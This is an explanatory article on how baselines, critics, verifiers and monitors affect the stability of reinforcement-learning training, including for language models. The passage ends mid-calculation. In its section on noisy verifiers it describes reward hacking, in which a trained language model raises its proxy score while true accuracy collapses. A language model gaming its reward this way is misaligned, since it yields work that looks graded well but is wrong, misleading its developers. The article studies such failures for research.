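# Arbiters in Machine Learning: Does a Referee Make Training More Stable?

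## What an arbiter does during training

An arbiter is a component that judges, corrects, combines or halts a learning system's updates during training. Examples include an answer key used to mark a language model's sums, a second network that predicts how well the first will do, and a script that stops a run when its scores fall. A system that learns by trial and error can suddenly lose its abilities or get steadily better at the wrong thing, so engineers add arbiters partly in the hope of making training more stable.

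The word "arbiter" has no settled technical meaning. *ARBITER* (2026) uses it for a way of choosing among several answers from a trained model, with no further training involved. *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that predict how chemical compounds act on cells, and its arbiter is the language model that picks the final prediction from a list of candidates. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) uses the name ArbiterOS for a layer of fixed rules around an agent. No established method is called "arbiter supervision", so evidence on whether referees stabilise training has to come from work on critics, verifiers, reward models and similar components.

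### A policy and its updates

Most of these components belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself. For example, a language model might be trained on a single question, "What is 7 × 8?", and at first answer 56 with probability 0.3 and 54 with probability 0.7. The part of the model that sets these probabilities is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. If the reward is 1 for 56 and 0 for 54, the average reward starts at 0.3, and training should raise it.

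A policy-gradient method does this by sampling an answer and adjusting the policy's parameters according to the reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the update as the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the answer was. If the toy policy has one parameter, θ, and answers 56 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the direction term is 1 − p = 0.7 after the answer 56 and −p = −0.3 after the answer 54. A sample of 56 then gives an update of 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, and a sample of 54 gives 0 × (−0.3) = 0. The average over many samples is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which equals the slope of the average reward with respect to θ.

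This estimate is unbiased, which means it is right on average. Its variance is high, which means single estimates scatter widely around that average. Seven samples in ten give 0 and the others give 0.7, so none gives the average of 0.21. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same weakness in REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, whose noisy estimates can slow learning.

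The usual remedy is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before the update, so that the learner responds to how much better or worse the reward is than expected. With a baseline of 0.3, a sample of 56 gives (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 = 0.49 and a sample of 54 gives (0 − 0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09. The average is still 0.21, but the variance drops from about 0.10 to about 0.03, and a wrong answer now also moves the policy towards 56. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that the baseline must not depend on the sampled answer once the question is fixed. Otherwise it can bias the gradient and pull the policy towards an inferior solution. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) constructs a baseline that reduces variance but still sometimes leads to a suboptimal policy.

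### Three questions inside "does it converge?"

Someone who asks whether training converges may be asking whether it is stable, whether it settles, or whether it settles on a good solution. Training is stable if it doesn't diverge, oscillate or suddenly lose performance. It converges if the learner stops changing much, though training can be stable and converge but still produce a poor solution.

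Suppose the answer key has a misprint and lists 54 as the product of 7 and 8. The average update is now −p(1 − p), or −0.21 at the start. Its size never exceeds a quarter, so training doesn't diverge. The update is always negative and shrinks as p approaches zero, so the policy settles on 54. The score according to the key climbs from 0.7 to nearly 1, while the share of correct answers falls from 0.3 to nearly 0. Adding a suitable baseline would reduce noise, but in a sense this would make matters worse, because the policy would reach the wrong answer more dependably.

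The proxy reward is the score the arbiter gives, and the true reward is the score a perfect arbiter would give. A verifier is a program or model that marks answers right or wrong. With the misprinted key, it makes both kinds of error: it accepts 54, a false positive, and rejects 56, a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, subtracts both error rates from one to get J, the share of the true signal that gets through a noisy verifier. Training plateaus when true performance stops improving below the level that clean training reaches, and it collapses when true performance falls, often to near zero.

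A real arbiter is usually wrong about some answers rather than all of them, and training makes the answers it wrongly rewards more common. In reward hacking, a policy raises the proxy reward without raising the true one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on school mathematics with a somewhat larger model as its judge. The true reward collapsed even though the judge had the correct answers, and the collapse coincided with a rise in the size of the gradient. That run gave a visible sign of trouble, which the toy policy with its misprinted key never would.

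### What the arbiter touches

Arbiters differ in the part of the training loop on which they act.

| What it touches | Typical arbiters | What it contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The size of an update | Baseline, critic | The reward to expect, for comparison |
| The target learned from | Slow copy of the learner | Predictions that change more slowly than the learner does |
| The score | Verifier, reward model, judge | The reward itself |
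| The mix of scores | Combination rule | One number made from several |
| The run | Monitor | A decision to continue, stop or go back |

A critic is a trained network that predicts the reward the policy will get from a given point onward, and its prediction often serves as the baseline. Some learners also use their own predictions in place of rewards not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping, so every update shifts the target of the next one. The slow copy gives a steadier target because it lags behind the learner. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls this "slowing down the moving target".

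Among the arbiters that supply the score, a reward model is a trained network that usually learns from human preferences, and a judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. A combination rule often just adds scores together. According to Ackermann and colleagues, rewards for mathematics commonly add a term for the correct answer to a term for the required format. If each term is worth one point, a wrong answer in the right format earns half the points. A monitor might track the gradient, or a score on questions kept out of training, and restore an earlier version of the policy when something looks wrong, but it leaves individual updates alone.

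The source of an arbiter's information matters as much as what the arbiter acts on. An external arbiter brings in information that the learner did not produce, such as an answer key or a test suite. An internal arbiter works from the learner's own outputs, weights or past versions. The toy policy shows how this difference affects the quality of the final solution. If we replace the answer key with a reward for whichever answer the policy gives most often, a large enough vote picks 54, which the policy gives 70 percent of the time, and training proceeds just as it did under the misprint. An internal arbiter can reduce noise and slow down change, but it cannot determine from this policy's answers that 7 × 8 is 56.

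Many systems use both kinds at once. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count four large models in a standard set-up for training a language model by reinforcement learning. One is the policy, and the other three, a reward model, a critic and a reference model, act as arbiters. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The reward model is also frozen, to keep the goal fixed, but the critic has to keep training because the rewards it predicts change with the policy.

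### PPO and GRPO

Two training methods recur in this literature. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the older one, PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO typically uses a critic to work out the advantage of each action, meaning how much better the action did than expected. It then takes several update steps on the same batch of samples. Schulman and colleagues found that, without a limit, these repeated steps often cause "destructively large policy updates". PPO therefore divides the new probability of an action by the old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The limit applies whether or not the advantage was right. In the toy case, a batch that favours 56 could raise its probability from 0.3 to about 0.36, but would then push it no further.

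Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it costs a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the end of an answer. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same question and scores answer i against the rest:

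A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, std is the standard deviation, and A_i is the advantage assigned to every token (word fragment) of that answer. If one answer in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The rewarded answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, none differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from that group.

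Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks the rule about independent baselines because it includes each answer's own reward, but this does little harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that subtracting the group mean differs only by a constant factor from subtracting the mean of the other answers, which is unbiased, so the step gets shorter but keeps its average direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has more effect, since it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi also note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

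Both methods often include a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities are from the reference model's. *DeepSeekMath* gives this penalty a weight of 0.04. With that weight, moving the toy policy from 0.3 to 0.9 on the answer 56 would add a penalty of about 0.03, while average reward would rise by 0.6. The penalty limits how far a faulty score can move the policy, but it also discourages good changes. Ackermann and colleagues observe that it slows training and may not improve the result, and that some recent systems have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

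### What counts as evidence

Running the same training with and without an arbiter is the cleanest way to find out what it does. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's limit on step size this way, using seven simulated robot tasks and three random seeds per task. A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training averaged 0.82 with the limit at its best setting and −0.39 without it. The negative average comes largely from one task, a running robot called half-cheetah, where unlimited updates left the policy far worse than random, so it overstates the typical damage. The gap is still wide, and the simulator's score is itself the goal, not a proxy for it. The best variant with an adaptive KL penalty instead of the limit reached 0.74, but its difference from 0.82 is much weaker evidence because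 there were only three seeds per task and no reported spread.

A test of a verifier should include a comparison run with random rewards, because a model can improve under reinforcement learning even when its rewards are meaningless. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training on random rewards and 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Researchers still dispute the reason, and the effect did not carry over to other model families. Comparing the model only before and after training would have made the verifier seem responsible for all 29.1 points.

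Random seeds affect results more than the habit of reporting single runs suggests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed, and the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar of ±3.4 points for a 1,000-question test. Testing adds its own noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models with 20 seeds each and found that accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest could vary by up to 15 percent. Single runs are even less reliable for judging stability, because training may either work or collapse. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, so a single run could have made training look either stable or unstable.

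Studies also have to report the true reward beside the proxy, or readers can't tell whether the policy found good solutions or learned to exploit errors in the grading. Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed runs. In practice the "true" reward comes from a better grader, perhaps a human or a stricter set of tests, and it can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi want every report to include it, along with the verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Few studies meet that standard, and the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from the Qwen family.

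## A baseline in a two-choice problem: what can be proved

A baseline is the simplest arbiter to analyse. As long as it doesn't depend on the sampled answer, a short proof shows that the average update stays the same. Let π(a) be the probability of answer a, r(a) its reward and b the baseline. The update after answer a is (r(a) − b) × ∇log π(a), where ∇ is the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. Averaged over all answers, the part that b multiplies is

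Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a). The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the 7 × 8 example, this gradient is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0. The proof doesn't require b to be accurate, so even a baseline of 1,000 would leave the average unchanged.

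The proof covers only the average of a single update, though. Each update changes the policy, and the policy determines what the learner samples next. Two baselines with the same average update can therefore lead to different final policies.

### How a run gets stuck on the worse choice

*Beyond variance reduction* shows this with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of two options ("arms") and receives a reward. The reward is always 1 for the better arm and 0 for the worse. As in the toy policy, a single parameter θ sets the probability of picking the better arm, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ).

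The training method is natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. Here that means dividing the ordinary update by p(1 − p). Ordinary updates become tiny when the policy is nearly certain, and the division removes this slowdown. With step size α, θ changes by

- α(1 − b)/p after the better arm, which has probability p
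- αb/(1 − p) after the worse arm, which has probability 1 − p

The average change is α(1 − b) + αb = α, so θ should rise by α per step whatever the baseline. The individual changes look very different, as they do here for p = 0.5 and α = 0.1:

| Baseline | Change after better arm | Change after worse arm | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
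| 2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.09 |

With a baseline of −1, even a reward of 0 counts as better than expected, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the arm it just picked. If it starts at p = 0.5 and picks the worse arm three times, p falls to 0.45, then 0.41, then 0.37. Every further pick of the worse arm lowers θ by at least 0.1, so p shrinks roughly exponentially and the learner becomes less and less likely to try the better arm and correct its mistake.

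*Beyond variance reduction* proves that this can go on forever. For a negative baseline and a starting value θ₀ of zero or less, the probability of picking the worse arm at every step is at least

(1 − e^θ₀) × (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

If p has already fallen to 0.1, then e^θ₀ is 1/9, and with α = 0.1 and b = −1 the formula gives about 0.31. From that point, the policy has at least a 31 percent chance of never trying the better arm again.

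θ rises on average even though it goes towards minus infinity in some runs, because the average includes a rare, large increase that never happens in a stuck run. At p = 0.01, picking the better arm would raise θ by 20, but this happens only about once in a hundred draws. The other 99 draws each lower θ by about 0.1, so the average change per draw is still about +0.1.

In a simulation with a baseline of −1, the share of 100 runs that ended on the worse arm rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent across three increasing step sizes, because larger steps made the policy settle sooner. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so they can't show that the trap is permanent, but the proof does.

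At p = 0.5, a baseline of 2 gives updates with the same average and variance as a baseline of −1, but it has the opposite effect. Even a reward of 1 is below the baseline, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat its last choice. It can't get trapped on the worse arm, but it can't settle on the better one either, because near p = 1 each pick of the better arm lowers θ by about 0.1. *Beyond variance reduction* calls the effect of the low baseline committal behaviour and the effect of the high baseline non-committal behaviour.

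The paper also works out how the policy's behaviour depends on where the baseline sits relative to 1 − p, the value that minimises variance in this bandit. A baseline more than 1 below that value can trap the policy, while one less than 1 away in either direction leads to the better arm. If the baseline is 1 or more above it, θ eventually passes any given level but may not stay there. Variance depends only on the distance from 1 − p, so it can't explain why a low baseline is more dangerous than an equally distant high one.

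### When the least noisy baseline is the wrong one

The least-variance baseline is guaranteed to be safe with two arms but not with three. If three arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts with equal probabilities, this baseline equals the average reward, about 0.57. The second arm's reward is higher than that, so picking the arm raises its probability. If the policy keeps picking it, the baseline falls towards 0.5 and the arm's advantage over the baseline grows. *Beyond variance reduction* proves that the policy can settle on the second arm permanently.

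A baseline between 0.7 and 1, such as 0.85, has more variance but reaches the best arm with probability 1. Only the best arm's reward is above the baseline, so every draw either raises that arm's parameter or lowers one of the others. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the rewards of the best and second-best arms are. A learner with that information would have little left to learn, so the theorem is more useful as a warning against judging baselines by their variance than as a method for choosing them.

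The practical risk also depends on the starting point. In simulations that started from equal probabilities, the least-variance baseline performed very well over 40 runs, even though failure is possible in principle. Failures appeared when the policy started with a strong preference for the poorer arms. When the baseline was the policy's own expected reward, which is what a perfect critic would predict, the policy reached the best arm from both starting points, though sometimes slowly.

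The paper then tests natural policy gradient on a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, where the learner has to pass goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. With the least-variance baseline lowered by 1, the learner ended up with a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines did better but did not reach the best possible score. With ordinary policy gradient, similar shifts made little difference on this grid, so the two-armed result doesn't carry over to every method.

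One remedy keeps the baseline but has the learner sample from a separate policy that gives every arm a minimum probability, then reweight the results to keep the updates unbiased. *Beyond variance reduction* proves that natural policy gradient then reaches the best arm with any bounded baseline, provided the minimum probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. The trap arises only when the update reinforces the last choice and the policy collects its own data, and this method removes the second condition.

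### What an exact baseline achieves

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy at a rate of O(1/t) when the baseline is the policy's exact expected reward. The expected shortfall from the best reward is then at most a constant divided by the number of updates. Without a baseline, the method can fail on a bandit whose arms all give positive rewards, because every reward reinforces the arm that produced it.

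Lower variance does not explain the baseline's effect. The size of the updates depends on a sum of terms r(a)²/π(a) without a baseline and (r(a) − V)²/π(a) with one, where V is the expected reward. As the policy becomes nearly certain, some π(a) approaches zero and both sums can grow without limit.

The paper's explanation is that the baseline makes updates less aggressive. In the three-armed problem, a policy that picks the arms with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 has an expected reward of 0.696. Without a baseline, another pick of the second arm counts as a reward of 0.7, but with the baseline it counts as only 0.004. The more often the policy picks an arm, the closer its expected reward gets to what that arm pays, so further picks add little. Once the best arm is likely enough to lift the expected reward above 0.7, picking the second arm makes the policy less likely to pick that arm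 again.

The slowing is enough if the chance of trying the other arm shrinks no faster than about 1/t. Suppose the learner has drawn one arm every time so far, and the chance of drawing the other at step t is 1/(t + 1). The probability of T identical draws is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(T + 1), which falls to zero as T grows, so the learner is sure to try the other arm eventually. If the chance shrinks as 1/(t + 1)² instead, the probability of T identical draws never falls below one half. Natural policy gradient without a baseline shrinks the chance exponentially, which is far too fast. With the exact baseline, it shrinks as about 1/t.

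The guarantee is less informative about how long training will take. Its constant depends on the lowest probability that the best arm has at any point in training, which can be tiny. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95, and the rewards were very noisy. The policy started with probability 0.88 on the second-best arm and stayed near it for about 8 million updates before it found the best one.

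The proof also assumes the learner knows two quantities that a real learner doesn't. The baseline is the true expected reward, and when rewards are noisy, the step size depends on the true average reward of the arm just picked. The paper leaves estimated baselines as an open question, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) calls the baseline in one earlier O(1/t) proof "unrealistic".

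### Ordinary policy gradient escapes, but perhaps very late

The permanent trap comes from how natural policy gradient rescales its updates. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that ordinary policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 without any baseline, at any constant step size, as long as no two arms have the same average reward. The update for a chosen arm contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as the arm becomes dominant. Even if the learner picked one arm forever, the gap between that arm's probability and 1 would shrink no faster than about 1/t. Ordinary policy gradient therefore already limits how fast it commits to an arm, as an exact baseline does for natural policy gradient.

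A guarantee of convergence with probability 1 does not limit how long convergence takes. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a bandit with two nearly equal good arms and many poor ones. The poor arms quickly lose probability to the two good arms, which gain it unevenly. Unless the step size is very small, which good arm gains more is effectively random, and that arm has nearly all the probability by the time the poor arms have faded. If it is the slightly worse one, the policy can keep losing reward for a very long time.

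To avoid this, the step size may have to be as small as the square of the gap between the two good arms. For a gap of 0.01, that is on the order of 0.0001. With only two arms, a step size just below 0.01 would be enough. Lattimore proves the bad case for a continuous-time approximation of policy gradient. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the guarantee for small steps to the ordinary step-by-step algorithm, but does not extend the proof of the bad case.

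So a method can be certain to converge and still look stuck throughout any practical run. *Beyond variance reduction* reports a small-scale example in which some runs of ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline had not found the best arm when the simulation ended.

### When the critic has to learn too

In practice the baseline usually comes from a critic that trains alongside the policy. If the critic only supplies a baseline, its errors don't bias the average update, because the proof of unbiasedness doesn't require the baseline to be accurate. But the errors can still determine where training ends up. For example, a critic that wrongly predicted −1 in the two-armed problem would produce the committal behaviour described above.

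Many methods also bootstrap from the critic's predictions, and the proof no longer applies when they do. If the policy learned from a critic that rated the worse arm 1 and the better arm 0, its average update would favor the worse arm. Convergence proofs for these actor-critic methods (the "actor" is the policy) therefore have to show that the critic's error stays under control as the policy changes.

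Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) did this by running the two learners at different speeds. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the actor's shrinks fast enough that its ratio to the critic's goes to zero. For example, if the critic's step size falls as t^−0.6 and the actor's as t^−0.9, the actor's is about 1.6 percent of the critic's after a million steps. By then the policy barely changes while the critic catches up, so the critic's predictions are nearly right for the current policy whenever they are used to update it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the critic as "quasi-stationary" from the actor's point of view.

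Besides the condition on speed, the theory has a condition on the critic, which is linear, meaning that it predicts reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. In the later paper *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis explain that these features should ideally cover the directions in which the actor can change its policy. The critic may then still be wrong, but its remaining error doesn't bias the actor's update. When both conditions are met, training converges to a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero. The actor therefore won't drift forever, but it may not reach the best policy.

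*A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) bounds the critic's average squared error when the actor's step size falls as t^−σ and the critic's as t^−ν, with σ larger than ν. The bound includes a term for the drift of the policy, which falls as t^(−2(σ−ν)). With σ = 0.6 and ν = 0.4, this term shrinks to about 0.004 after a million steps, leaving constants aside. With σ = 0.45 and the same ν, the actor's step size falls only slightly faster than the critic's, and the term is still about 0.25.

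Later work shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) drops the requirement that the ratio go to zero, partly because practical methods such as PPO don't satisfy it. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) makes the actor faster than the critic and still proves convergence. Training then resembles value iteration, in which the policy always follows the current value estimates as they gradually improve, whereas training with a faster critic resembles policy iteration, which evaluates a policy thoroughly before improving it. On small grid problems, the reversed version performed about as well as the usual one or slightly better.

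*Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) gives the most complete relaxation. The actor and critic both update at every step, with step sizes that shrink at the same rate, and the policy approaches the best one rather than only a stationary point. The number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data. No method can improve on this dependence on ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

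Their proof follows two errors, the policy's shortfall from the best policy and the critic's error about the current policy. Each shrinks on its own but leaks into the other. For an actor step size ω and a discount factor γ (the weight given to a reward one step later), one part of the argument is

new shortfall ≤ (1 − ω(1 − γ)) × old shortfall + (2ω/(1 − γ)) × critic error + a small extra term

With γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.01, each step shrinks the shortfall by 0.1 percent but can add up to 0.2 times the critic's error. The bound therefore guarantees progress only if the critic's error is less than about 1/200 of the shortfall. A matching inequality limits how much the changing policy disturbs the critic. When each error shrinks faster than the other increases it, both errors go to zero.

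This weakens the speed condition, but the actor's step size must still stay below a fixed fraction of the critic's, and that fraction depends on features of the environment that the learner doesn't know. The data also come from a separate policy that keeps trying every action, much like the sampling remedy for the two-armed bandit, so the theorem doesn't show that a critic can correct a policy that has stopped exploring. The sample bound grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)^14, which is 10^28 when γ is 0.99, though Hamza and Chen think this factor can probably be improved.

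Papers also disagree somewhat about how stable equal speeds are. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) keeps the speeds separate and still reaches the 1/ε² rate. It cites earlier work noting that single-speed methods lack a guarantee of long-run stability in almost every run. Hamza and Chen bound the expected squared shortfall, which is a different kind of guarantee. With suitably shrinking steps, their bound goes to zero, which rules out what happened in the bandit, where a fixed share of runs stayed stuck on a clearly worse policy.

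This theorem covers a critic that keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. It doesn't cover a critic for a language model, which needs a neural network because it has to score partial answers it was not trained on.

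## Critic networks in language-model training

The case for using a critic with language models rests on experiments. The critic is meant to assign credit to individual parts of a response. Suppose a model gets the first nine lines of a calculation right and then drops a minus sign in the tenth. The verifier marks the answer wrong, and GRPO makes all ten lines less likely. PPO uses a critic to give each token its own advantage, so the nine correct lines need not become less likely too.

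### From one reward to token-level credit

As Besta and colleagues explain, one pass of the critic over an answer yields a prediction of the final reward at every token. Bista notes that the critic is often just an extra output layer on the policy model. If V(s_t) is the prediction just before token t, the residual for that token is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The reward r_t is zero until the last token, and the prediction after the last token is zero. With language models, γ is usually 1, so the residual is simply the change in the prediction until the real reward arrives. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, adds up the current and later residuals with shrinking weights:

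A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Its effect is easiest to see in a short wrong answer, with each step treated as one token and γ = 1:

| Step | Prediction before it | Residual | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets up the equation correctly | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
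| States the wrong result | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With λ = 0, the first step gets credit even though the answer fails, but only because the critic's prediction rose from 0.5 to 0.7. If the prediction should not have risen, the step should not get that credit. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t). The critic is then only a baseline, and its errors don't bias the average update. The correct first step is penalized in this sample, and other samples with the same first step have to average out the penalty. Values of λ between 0 and 1 reduce noise by bootstrapping, but the critic's errors add some bias.

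### Why many teams dropped the critic

PPO with a critic was the usual way to train language models on human preferences. In early 2025 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong results with GRPO, which uses no critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, citing their memory use, their unreliable predictions and the simpler code possible without them.

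The complaint about unreliable predictions had some basis. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems by writing out long reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT) before answering. After 100 training steps, the model scored 35.8 percent with GRPO and 5.6 percent with ordinary PPO.

A bigger critic doesn't seem to help either. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed policy would succeed from a partial answer. Critics of all sizes ended with similar errors, and at each size the error varied sharply across ten random seeds.

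GRPO has its own drawbacks, which grow with task length. It needs several attempts at each question, and these are wasted if they all fail. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out computer tasks through a command line, with up to 300 or more tool calls per task. They point out that each group of attempts also has to wait for the slowest one to finish. In a GRPO trial, the model solved 46 of 89 test tasks at both step 10 and step 20, while their main PPO run had solved 50 by step 10 and reached 57 by step 110. However, two GRPO checkpoints are too few to establish which method works better.

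### When a critic pays off

Wei and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, with over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy update rule but computed advantages differently. PPO sampled one answer per question and GRPO up to 16, but both used the same batch size, the total number of answers per update.

The control tasks were Pendulum, where the policy balances a pole, and HalfCheetah, the running robot from the original PPO experiments. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions. The mathematics experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model, trained with three seeds per setting. In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model issued shell commands for up to 64 turns, with one seed per setting.

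They also varied how far PPO relied on its critic. A fixed λ gives the final reward a weight of λ^n at a token n places before the end, so λ = 0.95 leaves 0.6 percent after 100 tokens and practically nothing after 1,000. Wei and colleagues instead adapted λ to the answer's length L:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The final reward then keeps a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token of any long answer. The weight is almost zero for α = 0.1, 14 percent for α = 0.5 and 51 percent for α = 1.5, so a low α means heavy bootstrapping. The table gives average test scores in percent.

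| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
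| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperforms GRPO when batches are small, but its lead disappears as they grow. In mathematics, the best version of PPO is 2.7 points ahead at a batch size of 4 and level with GRPO by 1,024. At that size, heavily bootstrapped PPO has fallen 2 points behind GRPO. In terminal tasks, PPO leads by 5.9 points at a batch size of 512 but has no lead at 2,048.

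The control tasks show a similar pattern. At the largest batch size, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. It trailed in the other three, all against lightly bootstrapped PPO on the longer HalfCheetah episodes. GRPO also needed larger batches to overtake PPO when episodes were longer. Against heavily bootstrapped PPO in Pendulum, it took the lead at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 actions, at 256 for 25 actions and at 65,536 for 200 actions.

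The terminal results are the least certain because their error bars reflect repeated tests of a single trained model, not repeated training runs. The critics also saw information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers and grading tests. In mathematics, removing this information changed the average test score by at most 0.3 points, but Wei and colleagues did not repeat that check on terminal tasks.

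The experiment also provides more evidence about efficiency than about collapse. In mathematics, each run's score comes from its best checkpoint, which would hide a later decline. In the control tasks, runs ended close to their best performance with or without a critic. On a scale from 0 to 1, a run's best score was typically only about 0.0005 above the average of its last ten evaluations.

A critic adds computation to every update but can reduce the total if it lets the policy learn from fewer answers. In terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512, using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic beforehand, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Adding all 50 to this run would bring it to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. At a batch size of 2,048, however,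 GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation.

### Why the two methods cross over

Bootstrapping makes updates less noisy, but errors in the critic also turn their average away from the true gradient. Larger batches remove the noise and leave the error in direction. Wei and colleagues turn this into a formula with two quantities:

- The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
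- The noise scale v is the variance of an update from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average update.

Let m be the length of the average update. Averaging over B answers divides the variance by B, so the squared length of a batch's update averages m² + m²v/B, and its typical length is m√(1 + v/B). The part that points along the true gradient still averages cm. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

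expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + v/B)

As an illustration, suppose c = 0.8 and v = 200 with a critic, and c = 1 and v = 1,000 without one. At a batch size of 64, the expected cosine is 0.39 with the critic and 0.25 without, so the biased method points closer to the true gradient. At 16,384 the figures are 0.80 and 0.97. To find the crossover, we square both expressions and set them equal:

0.64 / (1 + 200/B) = 1 / (1 + 1,000/B)

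0.64 + 640/B = 1 + 200/B

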